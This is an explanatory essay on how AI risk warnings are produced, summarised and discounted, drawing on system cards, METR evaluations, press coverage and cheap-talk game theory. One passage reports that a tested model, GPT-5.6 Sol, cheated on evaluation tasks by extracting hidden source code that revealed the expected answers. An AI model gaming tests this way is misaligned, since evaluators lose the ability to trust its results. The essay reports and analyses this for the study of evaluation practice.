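# Exaggeration and Discounting in AI Risk Warnings and Evaluation Reports

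## How AI risk warnings are made and read

An AI risk warning is a statement that an AI system could cause serious harm or help a person cause it. Companies that build AI models issue such warnings about their own products. Outside testing groups, academic researchers, government institutes and automated systems that flag suspicious activity also issue them. The sender is whoever issues the warning, and the audience is whoever reads it and decides what to do, such as a regulator, a customer, an investor, an executive setting a release date or a member of the public.

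Readers can rarely check AI risk warnings. To repeat the tests behind them, a reader would need access to the model, specialist staff and sometimes details that nobody should publish. Readers must therefore decide how far to trust the sender, and senders know this when they choose their words. A sender who expects disbelief might overstate the danger to compensate, and readers who suspect this might then believe even less. Whether this happens with AI, and how often, is an open question.

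The most detailed warnings start as dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give material help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, reports its results in system cards, which are documents that accompany new models and describe their abilities, faults and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, and its chapter on biological weapons shows nearly every step between a test and a public statement.

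### From the test to the judgement

Anthropic starts from a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks, sets two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and deploy it. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a team would otherwise have to recruit.

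Testers can't let novices build a weapon to test CB-1, so they choose tasks that resemble parts of the work. For Mythos 5.1 they used three automated tests. The first consists of two long exercises in planning how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish, and the second is a set of multiple-choice virology questions with images. In the third, the model has to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. The choice of tasks matters a lot. Anthropic intends to drop the DNA test because its staff increasingly doubt that a good score means the design would work biologically.

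The next step is elicitation, which means prompting or tuning the model to perform as well as it can. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will get a low score even if it is capable of answering. Anthropic therefore ran much of this testing on an earlier "helpful-only" version, without the usual training against harmful requests. Even that version sometimes refused, and the company suspected that the version's scientific judgement was somewhat worse than the finished model's. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and a reader can't detect this from the score alone. A score from a helpful-only version, however, doesn't show what a customer could get out of the product, which has added filters.

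Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two planning exercises, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On the image questions it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. On the DNA test it met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, but even the "low concern" mark requires meeting them for all ten.

Scores also depend on rules that evaluators choose, such as how to count cheating. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model fails it half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated unusually often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR published all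 three estimates and considered none of them robust.

Besides scoring Mythos 5.1 with automated tests, Anthropic had specialists work through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its "uplift", the extra help it gave, from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could supply). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third chemist rated it 0.

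The company has to reduce all this to a yes or a no, and its wording of the same finding gets shorter and firmer from one part of the card to another. Next to the test results, Anthropic's staff wrote that the model's capabilities "may cross the CB-1 threshold". In the summary of findings, they called it "difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold" and explained that they had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having passed. In the executive summary, the part that most people read, they wrote "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", and noted a little later that they held this judgement with some uncertainty.

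Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 returned to the more careful verb in its executive summary: "we treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities". A company that is unsure whether a model is dangerous can treat it as dangerous as a precaution, without exaggerating the risk. But a hurried reader may well take "treat as having" to mean "has".

No formula connects the scores to the judgement. MCNAIR, which independently reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that the CB-2 decision rested mostly on what human testers had seen the model fail at. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card that followed in November, Mowshowitz (2026) called such assessments "a function of vibes". He agreed with the CB-2 decision and thought the method mostly leads to good decisions, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the answer. The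 step from scores to judgement seems to give a sender the most room to overstate or understate the risk.

### From the judgement to the headline

Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains that a system card assesses one model's abilities, while a risk report covers all the company's models, including those it uses only internally, and takes safeguards into account. Risk reports give an overall rating in words, and the February rating for known chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic can therefore say without contradiction that a model may be able to help a novice towards a weapon and that the risk is very low, because the first statement describes what the model could do without safeguards, while the second accounts for filters, user vetting and monitoring.

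Headlines can leave out the qualifications in a risk report. In a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the organisations using it, Anthropic argued that the risk was "very low but not negligible". NDTV's headline was *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, and SOFX's was *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026). Both referred to tests in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Anthropic had recorded instances of it "knowingly supporting, in small ways, efforts toward chemical weapon development", a finding NDTV quoted in a further story. Both headlines omitted "in small ways". The articles gave a fair account because they also reported the low overall rating, SOFX in its opening sentence and NDTV further down, but the headlines alone suggested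 a greater danger than Anthropic had described.

Press accounts don't always exaggerate the danger, though. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* put METR's main caveat in the headline. When Opus 5.5 came out, Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, led on performance and price and gave the CB-1 judgement no headline. Some accounts are wrong. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described the second "threat model" in Anthropic's August risk report as a category of smaller hazards. In Anthropic's documents, the second threat model on AI autonomy is about automated research fast enough to upset the global balance of power.

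Those who issue warnings also shorten their own findings. At the launch of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told a reporter that "you could try to synthesize something like COVID" and that the company's modelling suggested this might be possible. The article, preserved on Longterm Wiki, also includes the drier official wording, which describes a system that could "substantially increase" the ability of people with a basic science background. The two versions are compatible, but readers are more likely to remember the one that mentions COVID.

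### What senders and audiences stand to gain or lose

At each step somebody has reasons to state the danger high and reasons to state it low.

| Sender and audience | Reasons to state the danger high | Reasons to state it low | What the audience risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, to the developer's managers | Missing a danger would be the testers' failure | Colleagues want to release the model | Delaying a safe model or releasing an unsafe one |
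| Developer, to regulators, customers and investors | A dangerous model is also an impressive one, and candour earns trust | Crossing a threshold brings costly safeguards and official attention | Regulating, buying or investing on a false picture |
| Outside evaluator, to the public | Striking results show that the work matters | The developer controls access to the model | Relying on a check that is weaker than it looks |
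| Journalist, to readers | Alarm draws attention | A product launch is easier to explain | Fearing the wrong thing, or no longer listening |

Developers are in the most complicated position, because the abilities they warn about can also be selling points. On the launch page for its June 2026 models, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic warned that criminals could misuse Fable 5's abilities to "cause serious damage". A few lines later, it promoted Mythos 5 as having "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world".

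The warning also had drawbacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic set the model's safeguards so cautiously that they sometimes blocked harmless requests, and that by August it had cut the biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce such mistakes. Governments read these documents too. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend access to both models three days after the launch. That doesn't show that the company's warnings prompted the directive, but it gives developers reason to keep the directive in mind when they word their next warning.

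Investors may get yet another statement. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart in November 2026, both about the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. The company wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider the model to have met that threshold, though it was uncertain. In an amended share prospectus, it said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the whole company. Still, people who read only the card would get a different warning from people who read only the prospectus.

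Outside evaluators help with the problem of trust, within limits that METR itself describes. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) worked without pay and drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR said it had not tried to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR reported that it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR asked readers not to mistake the exercise for formal oversight.

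### The hypothesis and what it would take to show it

The hypothesis is that senders overstate risks because they expect doubt, and that audiences suspect this and discount the warnings further. Exaggeration here means stating a risk as higher, or better supported, than the sender believes it to be. It is strategic exaggeration when the sender means it to offset the discount they expect from the audience. Discounting means believing a risk to be lower than the sender literally stated. If audiences discount too much, they worry too little about dangers for which the sender has good evidence, and they disbelieve senders who never exaggerated as much as those who did.

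It is a plausible story, and parts of it could be true without the rest. Senders could inflate their warnings without any reader noticing, and readers could discount warnings that nobody had inflated. For the whole of it to hold, someone would have to show that:

1. Senders of AI warnings expect their audiences to believe less than they are told.
2. What senders publish is higher, or more confident, than what they privately believe. A prediction that turned out wrong doesn't establish this, and neither does a cautious safeguard.
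3. The expectation of doubt causes that gap. Marketing, a wish for attention or plain compression could each produce the same wording.
4. Audiences believe the risk to be lower than the warning literally says.
5. They do so because they suspect exaggeration, and not because they never read past the headline or were sceptical of AI risk all along.
6. Their discount is larger than the exaggeration, so that they end up below what the sender actually believes.

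The third is harder than it looks. In the Mythos 5.1 card, "may cross" in the test results became "has" in the executive summary. The need to summarise is enough to explain the change, but an outsider who saw only the two phrases couldn't distinguish this from an attempt to offset readers' scepticism by exaggerating. The sixth could also easily fail, since readers might discount warnings by about the right amount, or by too little.

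### An evaluator with one number to publish

A fictional evaluator has finished testing a new model and must report how much it would help a novice attacker, on a scale from 0 (no help) to 100 (everything the attacker needs). Her private rating is 10, and she may publish only a single number. Nobody else has seen the test transcripts, so nobody can check what she reports.

Some of her readers will take that number literally. Others assume that evaluators inflate their figures and will discount whatever she publishes. If she publishes 10, the second group will act as though the model were safer than she thinks it is. If she publishes a higher number, the second group may end up close to 10, but the literal readers will think the model is more dangerous than she does and may demand safeguards she would consider unnecessary. If her private rating ever comes out, everyone will trust her next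 report less. The developer would prefer a number below 10, and she needs its permission to test the next model.

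## Exaggeration, precaution and honest false alarms

A sender exaggerates when she states a higher risk than she believes at the time, whatever the risk turns out to be. If the evaluator whose private rating is 10 publishes 25, she exaggerates, even if the model later turns out to deserve a 40. If she publishes 10 and the model turns out to be harmless, she has made a mistake but hasn't exaggerated.

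### What counts as exaggeration

Most philosophers who write about lying agree that "sincerity is measured against the mind, not against the world," as Marsili puts it in *Lying and Insincerity*.

Speakers can overstate or understate their beliefs by degrees. In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili imagines a political leader who thinks that Iraq probably has weapons of mass destruction, with a confidence of about 0.75 on a scale where 1 is certainty. If he announces that Iraq certainly has them, he overstates his belief by 0.25. If he says that perhaps it has them (0.5), he understates it by the same amount. People tend to judge the overstatement more harshly, because "certainly" commits a speaker to the claim more firmly than "perhaps" does. On this account, though, a speaker lies only when he is more confident that the claim is false than that it is true. An evaluator who writes that a model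 crosses a threshold has exaggerated without lying if she thinks it 60 per cent likely, but she would be lying if she thought it 30 per cent likely.

A sender can also exaggerate how good the evidence is. US intelligence analysts grade this separately from likelihood, and researchers at the US National Intelligence University describe the two judgements as "distinct but related". For example, in the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), an official estimate of the country's nuclear programme, analysts assessed "with low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported some weapons-usable fissile material. They thought this was more likely than not, but their evidence was poor. An official who repeated the "probably" and dropped the "low confidence" would exaggerate the evidence without changing the probability.

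Because some readers discount whatever they read, exaggeration should be measured by what a trusting reader would take from the words, not by what a suspicious one ends up believing. Suppose the evaluator publishes 25 because she expects readers to cut it to 10, and they do. They end up with her real opinion, but she has still exaggerated, because 25 has an agreed meaning on her scale and she doesn't believe it. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, makes this distinction for economists. Whether a message is a lie depends on its accepted meaning, while whether it deceives depends on what the audience comes to believe. Sellers' inflated claims and overgenerous letters of recommendation can be lies that deceive nobody, if everyone sees through them.

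The table applies this to an evaluator who believes there is a 10 per cent chance that a model could give a novice serious help with a weapon.

| Case | What she does | Is it exaggeration? |
|---|---|---|
| Overstatement | She writes that the model probably could | Yes |
| Honest error | She writes 10 per cent, but her test had a flaw and the right figure was 1 | No, she reported her belief |
| Precaution | She writes 10 per cent and recommends stronger safeguards | No, the stakes justify the safeguards |
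| Selective emphasis | She describes only the model's most alarming answers | Yes, if she expects readers to infer more than 10 per cent |
| Correct warning of an unlikely danger | She writes 10 per cent and the model proves harmless | No, this should happen nine times in ten |

An outsider usually sees only the statement and, much later, the outcome. Showing that the statement was exaggerated requires evidence of what the speaker believed, such as an internal estimate or an early draft.

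### How often an honest sender should be wrong

Suppose a precaution costs C and averts a loss of L if the danger is real. If p is the probability of the danger, going without the precaution costs p × L on average. Taking it costs C whatever happens. The precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or

p > C/L

Under the cost-loss rule, if delaying a model costs 1 unit and could avert a loss of 20, the delay is worthwhile when the probability of that loss exceeds 1/20, or 5 per cent.

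A sender is calibrated if the dangers she rates at 10 per cent turn out to be real one time in ten. If she warns only of dangers with a probability of 5 to 10 per cent, at least nine in ten of her warnings will be false alarms. Her audience should still listen, because a hundred precautions against dangers of 8 per cent would cost 100 units and avert, on average, eight losses worth 160 units in total.

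The rule comes from work on weather forecasts. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applied it to Aesop's fable, putting the cost of the villagers' response at $60 (six people for an hour at $10 each) and the damage from a wolf at $600 (three sheep at $200 each). On those figures, the boy should have called for help whenever he thought a wolf at least 10 per cent likely, and as many as 90 per cent of his calls might have been false alarms. The villagers stopped responding at a false-alarm rate of around 67 per cent.

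The false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that turn out to be false alarms, depends on both the sender's threshold and how often each probability of danger comes up. If every probability from 0 to 100 per cent came up equally often, a sender with a 5 per cent threshold would also warn of many near-certain dangers, and by Roulston and Smith's formula only about 48 per cent of her warnings would be false alarms. When the danger is rare, most warnings are for probabilities just above the threshold, and the ratio is much higher. A reader who knows only that most of a sender's warnings were false alarms can therefore infer very little about her honesty.

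In a modern version of the fable, the boy cries that there is a 5 per cent chance of a wolf. On the first day the villagers come running, find no wolf and call him an alarmist. On the second day only some of them come. On the third day nobody comes, and the wolf eats them all. The moral is that people should expect many false alarms before an unlikely catastrophe and shouldn't take them as strong evidence that it won't happen.

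Two false alarms are weak evidence that the boy exaggerates. If he is right that there is a 5 per cent chance of a wolf each time he cries, two cries in a row will pass without one about 90 per cent of the time. Suppose a villager thinks it equally likely that the boy's figure is right and that the true chance is ten times smaller. After two false alarms, her confidence in his figure should drop only to 48 per cent. After 20 it should be 28 per cent, and after 60 about 6 per cent. Villagers can identify an alarmist from his track record, but they need dozens of comparable warnings to do so, and warnings of AI catastrophe don't come in such long series.

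Katja Grace, who researches the risks of AI, makes a more general case in an essay on how often an ideal person should cry wolf. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than turning out for nothing, it is worth putting up with as many as 99 false alarms to stop one attack. Grace doesn't defend Aesop's boy, who lied. But she thinks people now say "crying wolf" of anyone who was openly alarmed about something that turned out fine, and that people who see real risks from AI probably keep quiet for fear of that accusation. She recalls several people asking her whether AI safety researchers cried wolf over some earlier GPT model. She thinks the tempting reply, that nobody did, is harmful because anyone who gives it accepts that even one unfulfilled warning would be shameful.

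Grace also sees the opposite problem, that someone who only ever claims low probabilities could raise any number of alarms without being proved wrong. She would like people to collect detailed records of predictions and score them.

One reader objected that the shepherd and his neighbours have different stakes. A wolf might be 100 times as bad for the shepherd as a wasted warning, but only ten times as bad for his neighbours as a wasted trip. He should then shout when the chance of a wolf is above 1 per cent, but they should come only when it is above 10 per cent. At a 5 per cent chance, he is right to shout even though they are right not to come. After enough of these warnings, they may stay home even when a wolf is more likely.

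The objection is a good one, and it applies to AI, where the company that loses money by delaying a model is rarely the party that its misuse would hurt most. This mismatch also gives a sender a reason to exaggerate even when he is believed. The shepherd might say the chance is 10 per cent when he thinks it is 5, because his neighbours would believe either figure but wouldn't get out of bed for the lower one.

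Another reader pointed out that if people heed a warning and prevent the harm, the warning will look like a false alarm. The same could happen to a warning about a model that would have been dangerous without its developer's safeguards.

Roulston and Smith worked out the best warning threshold for a simple case in which false alarms do make people stop responding. They assumed that the share of people who comply equals the threshold, so a sender who waits until she is 60 per cent sure gets 60 per cent compliance. If precautions are cheap and all probabilities are equally common, the best threshold rises to about 58 per cent, close to the 60 per cent that the UK Met Office was using for early warnings of severe weather. When dangers are rare and audiences are very impatient with false alarms, raising the threshold reduces the expected cost by less than 5 per cent, because near-certain forecasts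 almost never come up.

A sender who raises her threshold in this way is keeping quiet about dangers she takes seriously, which may be worse than exaggerating. Roulston and Smith argue that anyone who issues a bare warning is making hidden assumptions about the audience's costs and patience. A forecaster who gives only the probability doesn't need to make those assumptions and has no reason to distort the figure. In the fable, the shepherd could tell his neighbours that the chance of a wolf is 5 per cent and let each decide whether to come.

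*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) offers some experimental support for this. Students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay 25 or 75 tokens to avoid a possible loss of 100. Some saw the probability of a loss in each round, some saw only a recommendation based on the cost-loss rule, and some saw both. Recommendations alone worked better when they supported the choice that was already best given the average risk, but probabilities were better at getting players to depart from that choice when they should. Bolton and Katok attribute this to the false certainty of the recommendations, which made players lose faith more quickly after a false alarm. Giving both captured most of the benefits. However, the players had no reason to suspect the forecasts of bias, so the experiment doesn't show whether a stated probability would also reassure readers who distrust the sender.

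### When readers are right to believe less

Readers who believe only part of a warning may be doing exactly what they should. Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that an evaluator flags 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 20 per cent of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and she flags 90 of them. She also flags 180 of the 900 safe ones. Of her 270 flags, 90 are right, so a flag raises the probability of danger from 10 per cent to 33. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

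P(dangerous, given a flag) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.33

Another evaluator flags as many of the dangerous models but also flags 60 per cent of the safe ones. Of her 630 flags, 90 are right, so a flag from her raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to only 14 per cent. If she flagged every model, a flag would leave that probability at 10 per cent.

If the flag reads "this model is dangerous", a reader who concludes that the chance of danger is 33 per cent has discounted it heavily and correctly. Sobel calls a belief rational when the reader derives it this way from the starting odds and the sender's actual habits. The reader can discount the flag without thinking the sender is dishonest. An evaluator who flags 60 per cent of safe models may be exaggerating, or her test may be crude, or she may have set a low threshold because a missed danger would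 be terrible. Her flag is equally strong evidence of danger in all three cases. A large discount is therefore poor evidence that readers suspect exaggeration.

Readers discount a warning wrongly when they misjudge the evaluator. If they mistake the careful evaluator for the one that flags too readily, they put the risk at 14 per cent instead of 33, and the opposite mistake leads them to put it at 33 instead of 14. To discount correctly, they would need to know how often the evaluator flags safe models. It is hard to see how anyone could work that out for AI yet, because when a flagged model causes no harm, it may have been safe, or luck or good safeguards may have prevented the harm.

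A discounted warning can still be worth acting on, depending on how much the precaution costs relative to the loss it averts. If it costs a fifth of that loss, the threshold for acting is a 20 per cent chance of danger, and readers should act on the careful evaluator's flag but not on the trigger-happy evaluator's. If the threshold is 5 per cent, they should take precautions before anyone flags anything, because the starting probability is already 10 per cent. They can then relax if a model isn't flagged, because its chance of being dangerous falls to 1.4 per cent with the careful evaluator and 2.7 per cent with the trigger-happy one. Even an evaluator who raises far too many alarms can therefore give readers useful information by not flagging a model.

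### Hard cases

"We cannot rule out" can cover almost any belief. The National Intelligence Council's Iran estimate included a glossary that defines the phrase as describing something unlikely or remote but serious enough to mention. The analysts wrote that they could not rule out that Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon from abroad, although they judged with moderate-to-high confidence that it didn't have one. A reader who had checked the glossary would not be misled. According to the glossary, analysts use "might" and "may" when they can't assess the likelihood at all, usually for lack of information.

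An AI evaluator who writes that "we cannot rule out" a danger might think it remote, or her tests might have been too weak to settle the question. She exaggerates if she thinks the danger remote but expects readers to take the phrase as a hint that it is likely, and she understates it if she privately thinks it 60 per cent likely. Readers cannot tell from the phrase alone whether she is doing either, so a percentage, even a rough one, would be clearer.

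Applying safeguards before anyone has shown that a model crosses a threshold is easier to judge, because it is an action and the cost-loss rule can justify it at a low probability. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* takes its formulation of the principle from the risk researcher Terje Aven. In that formulation, the principle likewise applies when an activity's consequences could be serious and are scientifically uncertain, even if nobody claims that they are likely. In its July 2025 *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI wrote that it had "decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, using the same careful verb, "treat", as Anthropic. Anthropic was also taking a precaution when it chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against attempts to get round the cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5. The width of a margin depends on how serious mistakes would be as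 well as how likely they are.

Actions can mislead too, though. Sobel's definition of deception covers anything a sender does to give the audience a worse picture of the facts. A company that put heavy safeguards on a model it privately thought harmless, to make the model look powerful, would deceive people without stating anything false.

Reporting the worst of many runs is harder to judge. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5 per cent of attempts. If an evaluator runs it 50 times, there is a 92 per cent chance that it will succeed at least once. If it does, she can truthfully write that the model completed the task. Whether this is a fair summary depends on the attacker. A hacker who can keep retrying and see at once when an attack works should care about the best of 50 runs, but a novice with 50 sets of laboratory instructions, 47 or 48 of them wrong, may be unable to tell which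 ones are right.

If the evaluator gives the number of attempts, readers can judge for themselves and she hasn't exaggerated. If she leaves it out, her sentence is still true but, in Sobel's terms, not the whole truth. It becomes an exaggeration if she realises that readers will take one success in 50 for the model's usual performance. But leaving out the 50 runs wouldn't always inflate the danger. An evaluator who reported only the 5 per cent average to readers worried about the persistent hacker would understate it.

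The remaining case is a true statement written to be misread. In an example Marsili uses, a student truthfully tells the dean that a professor was sober at yesterday's lecture, wanting the dean to conclude that the professor usually isn't. Most philosophers would call this misleading rather than lying. An evaluator does the same if she writes that a model "correctly explained how a dangerous virus spreads", knowing that any textbook explains it too and hoping readers will think the model revealed something that isn't public.

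This counts as exaggeration, because a trusting reader would come away believing in a greater danger than the evaluator does. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, takes a similar approach. As Sobel describes its guidelines, a company can deceive by omitting information, and the commission considers how a consumer acting reasonably would understand the claim and whether it would make a material difference to them. An evaluator who didn't foresee the misreading has only written a bad sentence, but she loses that excuse if she reprints it unchanged after learning how readers have taken it.

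## Why a sender who expects to be doubted overstates

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard economic model of what a sender reports when her readers know she wants a stronger response than the facts justify. Her messages are cheap talk, meaning they carry no direct penalty and nobody can check them.

### What free messages can convey

The sender knows the true danger x, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Readers see only her message and choose a response y, such as how strict to make the safeguards. They want y to equal x. The sender wants it to equal x + b, where b is her bias, and everyone knows how large b is. Each side's loss is the square of its distance from what it wants:

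reader's loss = (y − x)²

sender's loss = (y − x − b)²

Suppose b is 1/20, or 5 points on the fictional evaluator's scale from 0 to 100. If readers believed every number, she would publish 15 for a private rating of 10. Readers who worked this out would subtract 5, so she would publish 20, and they would then subtract 10. Because each side keeps adjusting to the other, she can't reliably convey exact ratings. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect reports only which of a few ranges the truth lies in. Their theorem was right, but the proof contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected in a *Corrigendum*.

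To find the ranges, call the cut-offs between them a₀ = 0, a₁, a₂ and so on up to 1. Readers who learn that the truth lies between two cut-offs respond with the midpoint. A sender whose x falls exactly on a cut-off must be indifferent between the messages on either side of it, because otherwise she and others close to her would switch. Her ideal response, aᵢ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

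aᵢ + b = ½ × [(aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2]

As Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Cheap Talk*, an MIT lecture, this simplifies to

aᵢ₊₁ = 2aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁ + 4b

Each range is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.2 when b is 1/20. Three ranges have widths of w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4. These must add up to 1, so w is 0.133. A fourth range wouldn't fit, because the extra widths alone would come to 1.2.

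| Message | Where the truth lies | Readers' response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Middle | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.3 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

The reports are vaguest at the dangerous end of the scale. "High" covers more than half the scale, so readers can't distinguish a fairly worrying model from a catastrophic one. This vagueness also keeps the sender honest about which range the risk falls in. If the true risk is 0.40, she wants readers to respond with 0.45, but she won't claim "high" because they would respond with 0.733, far more than she wants.

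Three vague messages are still much better than none. The formula in Jiang (2025), *Communication games between managers and market*, puts the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the response and the truth at 12.6 points on the evaluator's scale, compared with 28.9 if she published nothing.

Once the bias b reaches 1/4, the evaluator's reports convey no information. An evaluator with that bias who found no danger would want a response of 0.25. Readers would respond with 0 if she could prove that the danger was zero, and with 0.5, the midpoint of the scale, if they learned nothing. Both responses are equally far from what she wants. With any larger bias, she would prefer that readers learn nothing.

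Communication also breaks down if the sender wants as much alarm as possible whatever she finds, since she would always send the most alarming message. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a similar result for a model of conflict in which every type of sender wants the other side to cooperate. Messages in that model convey nothing if sending them doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff. They convey some information if sending a message lowers the payoff of some types more than others, even by an arbitrarily small amount.

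Even a sender who always wants more alarm might be able to compare two dangers credibly. In an example Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and doesn't care which one the buyer chooses. The seller can truthfully reveal which is better, which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Readers might likewise believe an evaluator who ranks a model's cyber risk above its biological risk, if she doesn't care which one alarms them.

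Crawford and Sobel's model predicts vagueness, but it doesn't determine whether the words are inflated. A sender could call her three ranges "low", "middle" and "high" or "severe", "extreme" and "catastrophic", and readers who knew the code would respond in the same way. Dean (2017), in lecture slides also called *Cheap Talk*, remarks that the sender "could use name of football teams instead!" Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) observe in *Bayesian Bullshit* that the standard model therefore contains no liars. The model produces exaggeration only if readers take the words literally or senders are penalized for departing from the literal meaning.

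### When some readers take the number literally

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, add the readers. A share α of the audience is credulous and believes whatever number the sender publishes. The rest are strategic: they know her habits and work back from the number to the truth. The sender cares about the average response, as a stock analyst cares about the market price. If she publishes m, that average is αm + (1 − α)x, and she wants it to equal x + b. Solving for m gives

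m = x + b/α

The fictional evaluator has a private rating of 10 and a bias of 5, so she wants the average response to be 15. A quarter of her readers are credulous, so she publishes 10 + 5/0.25 = 30. The credulous readers believe 30, while the other three-quarters, who are strategic, subtract 20 and arrive at her private rating of 10. The average response is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 = 15, as she wanted.

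The fewer credulous readers there are, the more she exaggerates, because a smaller group has to pull up the average. If half the readers were credulous, she would publish 20. With a tenth she would publish 60, and with a twentieth she would need to publish 110, which isn't on her scale. Teaching most of the audience to be sceptical would therefore leave the remaining credulous readers more misled than before.

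Crude scepticism also raises the number the evaluator publishes. Kartik and colleagues allow for readers who suspect inflation but can't work out how much. If the credulous quarter of readers took 10 per cent off everything they read, the evaluator would have to publish 33.3 to leave them believing 30. If they halved everything, she would have to publish 60.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, bias only reduces how much information the sender can convey, so a company would gain by insulating its evaluators from colleagues who want a particular answer. But a company with credulous readers gets the response it wants, so it has little reason to remove the bias and may not do so unless forced. Kartik and colleagues use this argument to explain why a regulator might force banks to separate their research from their investment banking.

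The sender does worse when she writes for a single reader, such as a regulator, who may or may not be credulous. On a scale without ends, she again adds b/α, where α is now the chance that the regulator is credulous. He responds with 10 three times in four and with 30 one time in four, but never with the 15 she wants. Her average squared loss is 75, compared with 25 if she could commit to telling the truth and always get 10. She will overstate even to a regulator who isn't credulous if she wrongly thinks he might be.

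Nobody seems to have measured α for AI warnings. Language models may also write or read some of these reports. According to *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers are still studying whether the models reproduce people's errors in weighing messages.

### How discounting and exaggeration feed each other

The formula b/α gives the amount of inflation at which both sides settle. A simple calculation, which goes beyond Kartik and colleagues' paper, shows one way they could get there. Suppose the evaluator reports on a series of models, all with a private rating of 10. Her suspicious readers begin by trusting her. After each report they find out how much she inflated it, and they subtract that amount from the next one. To keep the average response at 15, she has to set

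inflation = b + (1 − α) × previous inflation

| Report | Inflation | Published number | Suspicious readers believe | Credulous readers believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Second | 8.75 | 18.75 | 13.75 | 18.75 |
| Third | 11.6 | 21.6 | 12.8 | 21.6 |
| Fourth | 13.7 | 23.7 | 12.1 | 23.7 |
| Eventually | 20 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

This spiral levels off because a quarter of the readers never become suspicious, and their response limits how much she wants to exaggerate. If every reader were suspicious, the inflation would grow by 5 points with each report until it exceeded the scale.

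The suspicious readers in the table never discount too much. They correct for the inflation in the sender's last report, but she has already inflated the next one further, so their estimates are too high until the process settles and correct after that. Sceptical readers and inflated reports can therefore coexist for a long time without anyone underestimating the danger.

This discounting hurts an honest sender who joins late. Suppose readers already expect 20 points of inflation and an evaluator publishes her true rating of 10. Suspicious readers subtract 20 and get −10, which is off the scale. Kartik and colleagues assume that readers take a report below the lowest one they expect to mean the lowest possible value, here no risk. The average response across all readers is then 2.5. An honest 35 fares a little better, since suspicious readers take it for 15 and the average is 20. Announcing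 that she never inflates wouldn't set her apart, because an exaggerator would say the same.

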